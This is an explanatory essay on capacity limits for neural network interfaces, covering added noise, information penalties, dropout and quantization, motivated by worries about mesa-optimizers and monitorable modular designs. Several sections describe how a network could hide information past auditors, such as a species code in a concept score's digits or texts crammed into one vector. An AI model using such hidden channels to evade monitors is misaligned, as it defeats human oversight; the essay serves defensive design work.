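# Noise, information penalties and quantization as capacity limits on neural network interfaces

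## Why designers want interfaces with a known information limit

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs score well on examples. Engineers often build a learned system from several networks, or from one network with distinct parts. The interface between two parts is the set of values through which one passes information to the other. Even an interface of a few numbers that people have named can carry a lot of information, because a number with unlimited decimal places can hold any amount. Designers limit the flow in three main ways: adding random noise to the values, penalizing information during training, and quantizing the values, which means rounding each one to an option from a finite list.

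### The safety motive

Much of the interest in such limits comes from a worry in AI safety that a trained network may pursue an objective its designers didn't intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. The procedure that trains a neural network is an optimizer in this sense. Sometimes the trained network is one too, and they call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training favours whatever objective produced good scores on the training examples, and this may differ from the intended one. In their toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors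 and red furniture, the agent may navigate competently to the furniture.

In 2019 this was a theoretical possibility. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they have found a real, harmless example. They analyzed a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Nobody had programmed the network to plan, but its internal memory held routes for the boxes, and its computations extended these routes from both ends, pruned the ones that ran into walls and selected among the rest. The learned values also differed slightly from the training reward. The reward fell by 0.1 with every step, while the values stored along a route did not reflect its length.

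In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that the plan was spread over 59 of the 96 channels (grids of numbers) in the network's memory. When they erased what those 59 channels carried over from earlier moves, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They had to inspect every channel by hand, and still could not label 21 of them. The network has only 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, which is itself tiny by the standards of current language models. In a large network, a plan could be spread over vastly more values, too many for anyone to inspect one at a time.

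One response is to build the system so that its plans must pass through a point where people can inspect them. Hubinger and colleagues themselves suggested that many narrow AI services, each trained on a restricted task, might produce mesa-optimizers less often than one general system. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposed that some models draft plans, others criticize them and others carry them out. The plans pass between models as descriptions that the next component can interpret and, with some caveats, a person can too. Drexler adds in a footnote that "Plans are not Transformer activations," which are the raw internal numbers of a language model. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026), the most recent of these proposals, would split a single language model into labelled modules, for virology or deception for example, so that a monitor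 could see which ones are active at each step. Watts and Sokol's reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the models compute. They list "possible leakage" among the weaknesses of the approach.

That weakness matters for every design of this kind, because inspecting an interface helps only if little information can pass through unnoticed. *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* (johnswentworth, 2023) compares abundant and scarce information channels. Twelve people in one small house all know what the others are doing, and no group of them can form a separate unit. Fur trappers scattered over half of Montana form separate units without trying, since news travels only when someone visits the nearest town. The essay conjectures that neural networks start out like the trappers, with channels forming only under pressure from training. Erik Jenner replied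 with an admittedly unrealistic counterexample: a random network with layers of equal width and reversible operations throughout loses no information from input to output. On that evidence, designers cannot count on narrow channels arising by themselves.

### A bird classifier with a narrow middle

The interface in a concept bottleneck model can look much narrower than it is. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built models in two parts. The first part predicts human-named concepts from an image, and the second makes the final prediction from those concepts alone. Their bird model uses a dataset of 11,788 photographs. It predicts 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wing is black, and uses them to pick one of 200 species.

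People can change the concepts as well as read them. To intervene on a concept, a person overwrites its predicted value, usually with the correct one, and runs the second part again. For example, a birdwatcher who sees that a wing predicted to be black is only in shadow can correct that value and check whether the predicted species changes.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the concept predictor learns from photographs with human annotations, while the species predictor learns from the annotations themselves, which are all zeros and ones. In sequential training the concept predictor learns first, and the species predictor then learns from its outputs. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimize

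species error + λ × concept error,

where λ is a number that the designer picks to set how much accurate concepts matter. Under sequential and joint training the species predictor of the bird model receives a real-valued score for each concept, with anything above zero meaning "probably yes".

The weak point is that a concept's score can carry unrelated information in its last digits. For example, the score for "the wing is black" might be 2.60147, where 2.6 corresponds to 93% confidence that the wing is black and the last three digits identify the bird's species, numbered from 000 to 199. Changing the species number moves the confidence by less than 0.02 percentage points, so an auditor who checks how often the model is right about black wings will find nothing wrong. The species predictor could then ignore the other 111 concepts.

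A single linear layer can read such a code and identify any of the 200 species from one number. The bird model's species predictor is a layer of this kind. It multiplies the scores by weights, adds an offset for each species and picks the species with the highest total. Let v be the score assigned to a given species and x the score the predictor receives. A weight of 2v and an offset of −v² give that species the total 2vx − v², which equals x² − (x − v)². Since x² is the same for every species, the species whose v is closest to x has the highest total.

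Nothing suggests that any of Koh and colleagues' models contained a code this tidy, but joint training does favour any information in the scores that helps to identify the species, whatever the scores are labelled. With a related model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays, they found that a small λ let the concept values drift so far from their labels that replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. One would expect this if the scores held useful information besides the named concepts, because an intervention overwrites every digit. A mismatch in scale between the scores and the annotations could have the same effect, so the result does not prove that hidden information caused it.

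Leakage is information that a concept's value carries beyond the concept itself, and researchers have since found ways to measure it. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that sequential training reduces leakage, since the concept predictor is never trained on errors in predicting the species. Under independent training, the species predictor is trained only on zeros and ones, so it doesn't learn to use information encoded in the decimals.

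### Bits, mutual information and capacity

A claim about how much a score carries needs a unit. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, such as whether a fair coin came up heads. Entropy extends the idea to any uncertain outcome: it is the number of bits that one learns, on average, on finding out what happened. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

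H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. A label with ten equally likely classes has log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The fraction makes sense if we identify several labels together. Three such labels have 1,000 possible combinations, and ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024, so each label takes about 3.33 questions. In the bird example, 200 equally common species amount to 7.64 bits. A yes-or-no answer about black wings supplies at most 1 of those bits, while the three spare digits in the wing score can hold up to 9.97.

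Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, on average. It is the entropy of the first variable minus the entropy that remains after one has seen the second:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Suppose someone flips a coin repeatedly and reports each result over a line that loses one message in four, and the receiver can tell when a message is missing. If the coin is fair and the reports are honest, the receiver learns 0.75 bits per flip. If the coin lands on the same side nine times in ten, the receiver learns only 0.35 bits per flip. If the sender always reports "heads", the receiver learns nothing. The line is the same in all three cases, but the mutual information differs because it also depends on the inputs and on what the sender does with them.

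A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information it allows, whatever the sender does within the channel's rules. For this line, it is 0.75 bits per use. This number should matter more than any measurement to someone worried about a mesa-optimizer, because an auditor who measures 0.35 bits has tested only one set of inputs and one sender. New inputs or further training could raise that figure to as much as 0.75 without any change to the line, but no higher. Capacity is also a rate, so even a small capacity adds up if the interface runs all day. A thousand uses of this line can deliver up to 750 bits.

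A limit on the information passing through an interface also applies to everything downstream, because processing a message cannot add information about its source. This theorem is called the data processing inequality. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) defines a concept bottleneck model by the constraint that the predicted class depends on the image only through the predicted concepts. The predicted class therefore cannot contain more information about the image than the predicted concepts do. If the interface lets 5 bits through, the part of the model after it can recover at most 5 bits about the image, whatever that part's size or training.

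The theorem applies only when the interface is the only path information can take. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a direct connection from the image to the final prediction to make up for concepts missing from the list, but any such connection lets information bypass the interface. Bypasses can also arise unintentionally. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes a system of small reusable modules that share a hidden state, and warns that if larger agents replaced the modules, this state could become "an implicit channel between them".

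The inequality also applies only to the current input. It does not limit what the second part already stores in its weights from training, and Drexler explicitly says that arbitrarily capable models might fill any role in a modular system. A narrow interface therefore cannot stop a mesa-optimizer from forming inside a module, but it can limit what information about the current situation reaches that module and what the module can pass on.

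### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit is built into an interface and holds for every setting of the trained weights. If the designer of the bird model rounds each of the 112 scores to zero or one, at most 112 bits per photograph can pass through. A soft limit comes from a penalty during training, and the trained network may exceed it. Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction for a model's complexity, where the size of the network sets a hard limit and penalties only push training towards simpler solutions.

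A soft limit also has to penalize the right thing. The λ term in joint training penalizes wrong concept predictions, so it would barely penalize the species code in the digits of the wing score, which makes almost no concept prediction wrong. An information penalty would apply to those digits directly, but its strength would depend on its weight relative to the main objective.

The concept bottleneck literature uses "soft" and "hard" in a different sense. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), soft concepts are real values between zero and one, and hard concepts are values rounded to zero or one, which also creates a hard limit on the information they can carry.

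A proposed limit is useful only if it holds against a network trained to get around it and leaves few enough bits to constrain what the network can send. The rounded bird model still has 112 bits, and eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to name any of the 200 species. A jointly trained network could therefore, in principle, use eight of its concepts as a species code. Rounding doesn't prevent this, but it makes the code something an auditor could notice, because the network would get those eight concepts wrong much of the time.

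Limiting leakage can also reduce accuracy. The bird model of Koh and colleagues misidentified 19.9% of test photographs after joint training, 24.3% after sequential training and 24.0% after independent training, while a standard network without concepts misidentified 17.5%. Sequential and independent training leave less room for hidden codes, and their error rates were about four points higher than that of joint training. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because joint training can also improve the concepts in legitimate ways. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is worth keeping, since real lists of concepts nearly always omit something the task requires. If a list of animal features leaves out scales, a model restricted to that list will have trouble recognizing a reptile.

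## How fixed noise gives a real-valued signal a finite capacity

In the bird example, three spare digits of the wing score encoded a species, but a sender could use as many digits as the number has. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives the conversion as about 3.32 bits per decimal digit. A number with 1,000 digits therefore holds about 3,322 bits, enough for some 400 characters of plain text. An exact real number has no last digit, so an interface made of one has unlimited capacity. Computers round their numbers, but a common format still leaves 32 bits for each, over four times what it takes to name one of the 200 species.

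Ordinary neural networks have the same property. Most are deterministic once trained, so the same input always produces the same internal values. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that in such a network the mutual information between the input and any hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The theorem assumes that at least part of the input varies continuously and that the activation function, the curve each neuron applies to its weighted sum, is never flat. The tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, meets this condition. The ReLU function fails it because it replaces all negative numbers with zero, and for some weights a ReLU layer produces only a few distinct values, which makes the mutual information finite.

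If the inputs come from a finite list, the information a layer carries about them, in bits, cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the list's length. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, the limit is 12 bits. Deterministic networks with tanh neurons almost always carry all 12 bits through every layer, regardless of how well they have learned their task.

A layer can have fewer neurons than the one before it without losing information about the input. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, explains that a deterministic network can encode its input in "arbitrarily fine variations" of a layer's values, even when deeper layers are narrower. Suppose the input consists of two readings, 0.314 and 0.271. A neuron with weights of 1 and 0.001 adds them up to 0.314271, which contains both readings. Arbitrary weights also preserve both readings, though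 less legibly, because different inputs from a finite list almost never produce exactly the same sum. When the readings are exact real numbers, the sum no longer determines both of them, but it still has infinitely many digits that depend on the input, so its information about the input is still infinite.

A common way to estimate the information in a layer is to sort its values into bins and count how often each bin occurs, but an auditor who does this can easily underestimate how much the layer passes on. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) used this method on a deterministic network with 4,096 possible inputs. Their estimates changed considerably with bin size and approached the full 12 bits as the bins shrank. Coarser bins gave lower estimates only because they discarded digits from the auditor's records, while the next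 layer still received every digit.

### The capacity of a Gaussian channel

Suppose the channel now adds random noise with a typical size of 0.1. The sender picks a value between −1 and 1, and the receiver gets that value plus the noise. A receiver who reads 0.52 can conclude that the sender probably picked something between 0.3 and 0.7, but cannot tell whether it was 0.52 or 0.52001, because the two produce practically the same readings. The receiver can distinguish only a handful of well-spaced values. In lecture slides on this kind of channel, Xie describes capacity as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable inputs, and notes that it is infinite if the noise is zero or if nothing limits the input's power.

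A receiver gets Y = X + Z, where X is the signal and Z is the noise. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), has an average of zero and is independent of the signal. Let P be the power of the signal and N the power of the noise, where power means the average of the squared values.

The derivation uses differential entropy, written h, which is the average of −log₂ of a variable's probability density. A single differential entropy is not a number of bits, and it can even be negative, but the difference between two of them is. The mutual information is

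I(X; Y) = h(Y) − h(Y | X).

Given X, the only uncertainty in Y comes from the noise. The second term is therefore the differential entropy of the noise, which is ½ log₂(2πeN) for a Gaussian.

The first term has a ceiling. Signal and noise are independent, so their powers add, and Y has a power of at most P + N. Among all variables with a given power, the Gaussian has the highest differential entropy. Hence h(Y) is at most ½ log₂(2πe(P + N)). Subtracting one from the other leaves

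C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

bits per value and per use. The sender reaches this maximum by choosing values that themselves follow a bell curve with power P.

A geometric argument gives the same formula. Shannon's *Communication in the Presence of Noise* represents messages and signals as points in a space, so the n values sent over n uses of a channel form one point in n dimensions. Noise moves this point by a distance of about √(nN), so the receiver can only place the original point within a ball of that radius. All the received points lie within a larger ball, of radius √(n(P + N)). To tell messages apart reliably, the receiver needs their noise balls not to overlap, and comparing volumes shows that at most (1 + P/N)^(n/2) of them fit. The logarithm of this number, divided by n, is the capacity. At P/N = 100, for example, each use can carry about as much information as a choice among ten distinct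 levels.

Shannon also proved that a suitable code spread over many uses of the channel can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below capacity, and that no code, including one found by training, can do so at rates above it.

Adding noise with a typical size of 0.1 to the wing score would wipe out the species code in its last digits. Those digits shift the score by less than 0.002, so by the formula they would carry less than 0.0001 bits. The noise would hardly affect the concept itself, since a score of 2.6 that arrives as 2.5 or 2.7 still means a confidence of 92% or 94% that the wing is black.

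However, a network trained with the noise in place could move its code into more significant digits. If the average square of the score can be as high as 6.76, which is 2.6 squared, then P/N is 676 and the capacity is 4.7 bits. That is enough to narrow 200 species down to about eight. To use all of that capacity for the code, the network would have to stop reporting the wing's colour, which an auditor could notice.

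### Sixteen noisy values

If an interface has 16 values, each with independent noise as strong as its signal, then each value can carry ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, and together they can carry 8 bits per use. This is slightly more than the 7.64 bits needed to name a species, although a single use would still produce errors.

If the sender multiplies its values by ten while the noise stays the same, the signal power rises a hundredfold. Each value then carries ½ log₂ 101, or 3.33 bits, and the 16 together carry 53 bits.

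Getting the total down to 1 bit takes much more noise. Each value can then carry only 1/16 of a bit, so 1 + P/N must equal 2^(1/8), or about 1.09. The noise must therefore have about 11 times the signal's power, so its typical size is a little over three times the signal's.

| P/N | Bits per value | Bits for 16 values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 6.64 | 106 |

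In the lower rows, making the signal ten times larger adds about one decimal digit, or 3.3 bits, to each value. In the top row, capacity is almost proportional to P/N, so doubling the noise power roughly halves it. Reducing the number of values lowers the total capacity when each value is noisy, but has no effect when the values are exact. For example, at P/N = 1, 16 values carry 8 bits and four carry 2.

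The limit given by the formula applies both to hidden information and to the information the interface is meant to pass. If the second module needs 20 bits about each photograph to do its job, an interface limited to 8 bits will hurt its performance, even if the first module sends no hidden information.

### Conditions for a hard limit

The 16 values are limited to 8 bits only as long as training cannot change the signal-to-noise ratio or bypass the noise.

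A trained network can raise P just by increasing its weights. Goldfeld and colleagues saw something like this in a small network with noise on every hidden neuron. With ReLU neurons, whose outputs have no upper limit, positive values grew without bound, and their extra spread offset the information lost when other inputs merged at zero. Designers can prevent this growth by clipping each value to a fixed range before adding the noise. With a range from −1 to 1, P cannot exceed 1.

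They can also normalize the values by rescaling each set of 16 to the same total power. The network can still divide that power unevenly among the values, but an even division gives the highest capacity. Putting all the power into one value would cut the capacity from 8 bits to 2. Rescaling after the noise is added doesn't change the capacity, because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

The clipping or normalizing has to apply to every message. A limit on average power over the training data would let a network send small values on ordinary inputs and an enormous value on a rare one. Someone worried about a mesa-optimizer would care most about those rare inputs.

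The trained weights must also be unable to change the noise level. If a network can set its own noise and its predictions improve with more information, training will tend to reduce the noise. The variational information bottleneck lets a network learn its noise levels but penalizes the information that gets through, which makes the limit soft.

Noise doesn't limit capacity if the receiver can work out what it was. Computers usually generate random numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number called a seed, so a receiver with access to the seed could regenerate the noise, subtract it and recover the exact signal. If the designer adds the same random vector every time, the network will learn to handle it as a constant offset. If all 16 values share one random number, the receiver can cancel it by subtracting one value from another. The noise therefore has to be drawn again for each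 use and independently for each value.

The sender must not know the noise in advance either. If it does, it can add a correction smaller than 0.001 that makes the digits of the sum from the fourth decimal place onward encode any message. The receiver can read those digits without knowing the noise, so the capacity is unlimited again.

Capacity also adds up over repeated uses. If a sender simply repeats one value 100 times at P/N = 1, the receiver can average the readings, which reduces the noise power by a factor of 100 and yields up to 3.3 bits. A good code could send 50 bits in the same 100 uses. To limit the total information sent, a designer has to limit the number of uses as well as the capacity of each.

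Finally, the signal must have no path around the interface. Alomrani (2021) points out in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* that many modern networks violate this condition by design. They contain residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back in later. If a noisy layer is bypassed this way, its noise does not limit the information that gets through, because the residual connection carries the exact values. The designer would have to add the noise after the two paths join, at a point that every path crosses.

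### Why some noise leaves the capacity unlimited

Even noise that meets all these conditions may leave the capacity infinite. Suppose the channel adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability. If the sender keeps its values between 0 and 0.1, the reading is positive when the channel added 0.1 and negative when it subtracted 0.1, so the receiver can undo the change exactly. Gaussian noise can take any real value, so the receiver can never tell from a reading exactly which value the noise took.

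Dropout, a widely used training technique, has the same problem. It multiplies the outputs of neurons by random factors, originally to keep networks from fitting their training examples too closely. In binary dropout, the most basic version, each factor is either one or zero. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved that binary dropout leaves the mutual information between a continuous input and the layer infinite, under the same assumptions as Amjad and Geiger's theorem.

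Their proof is short. Let B be the pattern of neurons that are on and off, and Z the layer's output. Then

I(X; Z) ≥ I(X; Z | B) − H(B).

The last term is the information the receiver can lose by not knowing which neurons are on. It is at most one bit per neuron, because each neuron is either on or off. The term before it is infinite, because there is some chance that every neuron is on and the receiver gets the exact values. With ten neurons that each stay on 80% of the time, this happens in about 11% of uses. Subtracting the finite last term from the infinite one still leaves an infinite number of bits.

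The line that loses one message in four likewise has a capacity of 0.75 bits per message only because each message is a single bit. If each message were an exact real number, the three in four that arrived would carry unlimited information.

Adilova and colleagues extended the result to every distribution of on-off patterns. The information is zero if the patterns always cut the connection completely and infinite otherwise, so changing the dropout rate cannot limit it to a few bits.

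Dropout can also multiply each value by a random factor drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian centered on one. Under this Gaussian dropout, a value of 0.5 might arrive as 0.47 or 0.56, so its later digits no longer mean anything. Adilova and colleagues proved that the information is then finite, provided that the input is bounded and the noise is neither too concentrated nor too spread out. The layer's values must also not cluster too closely around zero. The paper includes an artificial example that violates this last condition, but ordinary ReLU networks satisfy it if the input's probability density is bounded.

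The condition about zero reflects a weakness of multiplicative noise as a hard limit. Multiplying by a random factor changes a value by some percentage, so small values receive small noise. With noise of about 10%, a receiver can easily tell 1 from 0.1, 0.1 from 0.01, and so on. A sender that uses 32 such levels transmits 5 bits, all within the range from 0 to 1, and can always add another level closer to zero. The theorem guarantees a finite amount of information for each network that meets its conditions, but no single bound covers all settings of the weights. Clipping doesn't help, because the extra levels lie near zero. Adding noise of fixed size would make those levels indistinguishable.

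Information dropout, a variant by Achille and Soatto, has the additional problem that the network learns the strength of the noise. In their experiments, they kept the noise variance below 0.7. Adilova and colleagues note that finite information also requires a minimum variance, because otherwise the network could make the noise vanish.

Networks with continuous dropout can still classify accurately. Adilova and colleagues trained two small networks with Gaussian dropout on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the networks classified 99% and 97% of the digits correctly. A larger network with a noisy layer of 128 neurons reached 94% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ten classes, a layer can hold at most 3.32 bits of information about the class. The noisy layers often held orders of magnitude more information about the image than about its class,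 so the noise left plenty of room for information besides the class.

### Noisy networks in practice

Goldfeld and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and measurement, so that they estimated the information the next layer actually received.

Their simplest case has a single tanh neuron with noise of typical size 0.01. It receives one of four inputs, −3, −1, 1 or 3, and has to separate 3 from the others. At the start of training its weight is zero, so all four inputs produce the same output, which carries no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart and the information rises towards the 2 bits needed to identify one of four inputs. Later, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 converge at the lower end of the tanh range, where the noise makes them hard to tell apart, and the information drops again. The noise stays the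 same throughout training, and the capacity formula allows up to 6.6 bits the whole time.

Goldfeld and colleagues next tested a network with 4,096 possible inputs, two output classes and hidden layers that narrow from ten neurons to three. With noise of 0.005, it classified 97% of test cases correctly. In the three-neuron layer, the information rose for the first 28 passes through the training data and started to fall after about 80, as inputs of the same class gathered in tight clusters. When they constrained the weights in a way that discouraged clustering, the fall disappeared almost entirely, and accuracy was 98%.

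The information in this network fell because training merged inputs that the task treats alike, not because of the noise. Three values between −1 and 1 with noise of 0.005 have a capacity of up to 22.9 bits, and 12 bits are enough to identify every input. The channel would have allowed a different training objective to keep the merged inputs apart.

These experiments also show that measuring information is harder than calculating a capacity, which requires only the signal limit, the noise level and the number of values. To guarantee an error of at most 0.8 nats (about 1.2 bits) in this small network, the bound that Goldfeld and colleagues proved for their estimator requires 4 billion samples. They used 4 million after checking that more did not change the results. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

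For a more realistic test, they trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, on MNIST with different amounts of noise. The table shows the average number of errors over eight training runs, on what appear to be the usual 10,000 validation images. The last column shows the result of the Gaussian formula for the networks' layer of 128 tanh neurons, assuming the highest power that tanh allows.

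| Typical size of noise | Errors | Capacity of the 128-neuron layer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | unlimited |
| 0.05 | 50 | 553 bits |
| 0.1 | 51 | 426 bits |
| 0.2 | 86 | 301 bits |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 149 bits |

Noise of up to 0.1 during training added almost no errors, and noise of 0.5 ruined the classifier. But Goldfeld and colleagues switched the noise off for these tests, as engineers normally do with dropout. The error counts therefore come from networks that were trained under a capacity limit but tested without it, and they don't measure how well the networks would have done with the noise on. A designer who wants a hard limit has to leave the noise on whenever the system runs.

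Even with the noise on, none of these settings would restrict the layer much. Identifying a digit takes 3.32 bits and identifying one of 10,000 images takes 13.3, far less than the 149 bits that remain at the highest noise level. A wide layer has capacity to spare even if each value is very coarse. When Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only the sign of each neuron's output in a noiseless version of the network, nearly every image still had a unique pattern.

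Limiting 128 values to 10 bits in total would need noise with a typical size of about 3, six times the level at which the errors reached 2,200. Four values with noise of only 0.2 have a capacity of at most 9.4 bits. A few moderately noisy values therefore look more practical for setting a small limit than many very noisy ones, though the MNIST experiments did not include an interface that narrow.

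## What finite precision permits in a language model's vectors and text

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a digital interface has a hard limit on how much information it can carry, even without added noise. This limit is very loose. In *GILBO*, Alemi and Fischer (2018) calculated, and confirmed numerically, that storing a random number between −1 and 1 as a 32-bit float, a standard format for decimals, preserves 26 bits of information about it.

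A float works like scientific notation in base two, with a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of digits. The sign accounts for 1 of the 26 bits and the stored digits for 23. The exponent adds 2 bits on average, because half of all numbers in the range are larger than 0.5 in size, a quarter lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on.

The 26 bits are the mutual information for numbers spread evenly over the range, and the capacity is higher. About 2.1 billion different floats lie between −1 and 1, most extremely close to zero, so a sender that can choose freely among them can transmit 31 bits. The number of floats is finite, unlike the number of levels a sender can use under multiplicative noise. Much coarser rounding gives a much lower limit, as in another of Alemi and Fischer's examples, where a function keeps only the sign of the number and transmits 1 bit.

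Language models pass information in vectors, which are lists of numbers. They split text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turn each token into a vector before processing it. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, point out that a vector of 2,048 values in a 16-bit format has room for 32,768 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes at most 17 bits. A vector that normally represents one token therefore has room for about 1,931 tokens.

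### 1,568 tokens in one vector

Kuratov and colleagues tested how much of this capacity a language model can use. They put one extra vector in front of a text and adjusted its values, in up to 5,000 small steps, to make the model predict the text as accurately as possible. The model's weights stayed fixed and each text got its own vector, so any information specific to a text had to come from its vector. They tried 50 texts at each of several lengths and looked for the greatest length at which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly.

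For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights and vectors of 4,096 values, that length was 1,568 tokens, or a few pages of a book.

The number of tokens overstates what the vector contributes, because a language model can predict many tokens of ordinary prose without it. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured an information gain in bits. They summed −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in the text. This sum is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the text to someone who already has the model. The information gain is how much the vector lowers this sum.

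| Text given to Llama-3.1-8B | Longest text, in tokens | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction newer than the model | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

The model managed only half as many tokens when the words were random, but the information gain was nearly the same. The number of bits therefore limits capacity, and predictable text uses fewer bits per token. The fan fiction result also makes it unlikely that the model was simply recalling books from its training data.

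A vector of 4,096 values with 16 bits each has a nominal capacity of 65,536 bits, so the model used about 7% of it. That is 1.2 bits per value, about what the Gaussian formula allows when the signal has four times the power of the noise. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B used 6% of its 32,768 bits. The total rose almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and with 16 vectors the smaller model reproduced 7,168 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors would be enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce all of *The Hobbit*.

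In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) identified a problem that the 99% threshold hides. In Kuratov and colleagues' test, the model received the correct earlier tokens at every step, but when it had to write the text on its own, one early mistake could throw off everything after it. Writing on its own from vectors made in the original way, Llama-3.1-8B got only 40% of the tokens right on average, and the results varied enormously between texts. Tarasov and colleagues then built up each text one token at a time, continuing only when the model could reproduce everything so far without error. Llama-3.1-8B still reached 1,438 tokens on average, with an information gain of 4,391 bits, so the original estimate holds up fairly well.

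These figures depend on the receiver as well as on the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first layer, retrained it briefly to repair the damage, and found that it could recover only 97 tokens from a vector. With four layers it recovered 400, and with all 32 it recovered 1,438, although the vector had the same nominal capacity each time. For someone worried about hidden messages, 4,866 bits is therefore better treated as a lower bound than an upper bound, because a model could recover that much without being trained for the purpose, and a receiver trained together with its sender might recover more.

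The sender's advantage was unrealistic, however, because finding a vector for a long text took 10 to 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, while a module in a running system has to produce its output in one pass. Kuratov and colleagues put the best lossless compression by networks trained to encode text in one pass at around ten tokens per vector, less than a hundredth of what their own method achieved. At about 3 bits per token, the average for the book texts, ten tokens hold about 30 bits, which is still nearly four times the number needed to name one of the 200 bird species.

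Part of the reason may be that the vectors don't follow a simple code. Kuratov and colleagues got very different vectors for the same text when they started from different random values, and blends of two working vectors produced errors. Tarasov and colleagues looked for a common pattern by confining the vectors for 50 texts to one shared set of 256 directions, which they trained along with the vectors. A small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, then reproduced 742 tokens per text. When they kept those directions fixed for 50 new texts, it reproduced only 9 tokens per text. Nothing in the interface limits encoders to ten tokens per vector, so a better training method alone could raise that number.

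A vector that holds this much information also interferes with the receiver's other work. Tarasov and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B a passage and asked it multiple-choice questions about how the passage continues. Adding a vector that encoded the same passage lowered its accuracy from 62% to 41%. On a test where the model had to write out its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, although a random vector did little harm. An auditor would notice such damage. But these models were frozen, and a network trained with such messages could perhaps learn to read them without losing its other abilities.

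### What four-bit rounding leaves

Engineers have been rounding the values inside language models more and more coarsely, mainly to save time, memory and energy. Their results give some idea of how much precision a model can lose before it stops working well.

Rounding a network's activations, the values it computes from its current input, limits how much information one part can pass to another, but rounding its weights does not. The model in the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) has weights of −1, 0 and 1 in its main layers, but the activations entering those layers have 8 bits each.

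NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVFP4, a prominent low-precision format from the chip maker. The format stores each value in 4 bits, as a plus or minus sign and one of the levels 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Every block of 16 values also shares an 8-bit scale that stretches or shrinks these levels to fit the block, which adds half a bit per value.

| Format of each value | Bits per value | Nominal bits in a vector of 4,096 values |
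|---|---|---|
| 16-bit float | 16 | 65,536 |
| 8-bit integer | 8 | 32,768 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 18,432 |
| 4-bit integer | 4 | 16,384 |
| Three levels | 1.58 | 6,492 |
| Two levels | 1 | 4,096 |

The integer rows omit a shared scale, which adds very little if there is one per vector. Every format in the table except the last can hold the 4,866 bits that let Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,568 tokens. Rounding one of Kuratov and colleagues' finished vectors to 4 bits per number might well destroy its text, but a sender trained with the rounding in place could learn to use the remaining levels, as with added noise. *BWTA* (2026) proposes activations with only three levels for language models, which would still leave 6,492 bits.

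Models trained with 4-bit rounding lose little accuracy. NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with a version trained at 8 bits. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The gap was wider in coding, at 56.7% against 59.5%. However, NVIDIA tested both models in BF16, a 16-bit format, so these scores don't measure accuracy at the precision used in training. Goldfeld and colleagues' image classifiers were likewise trained with noise and tested without it.

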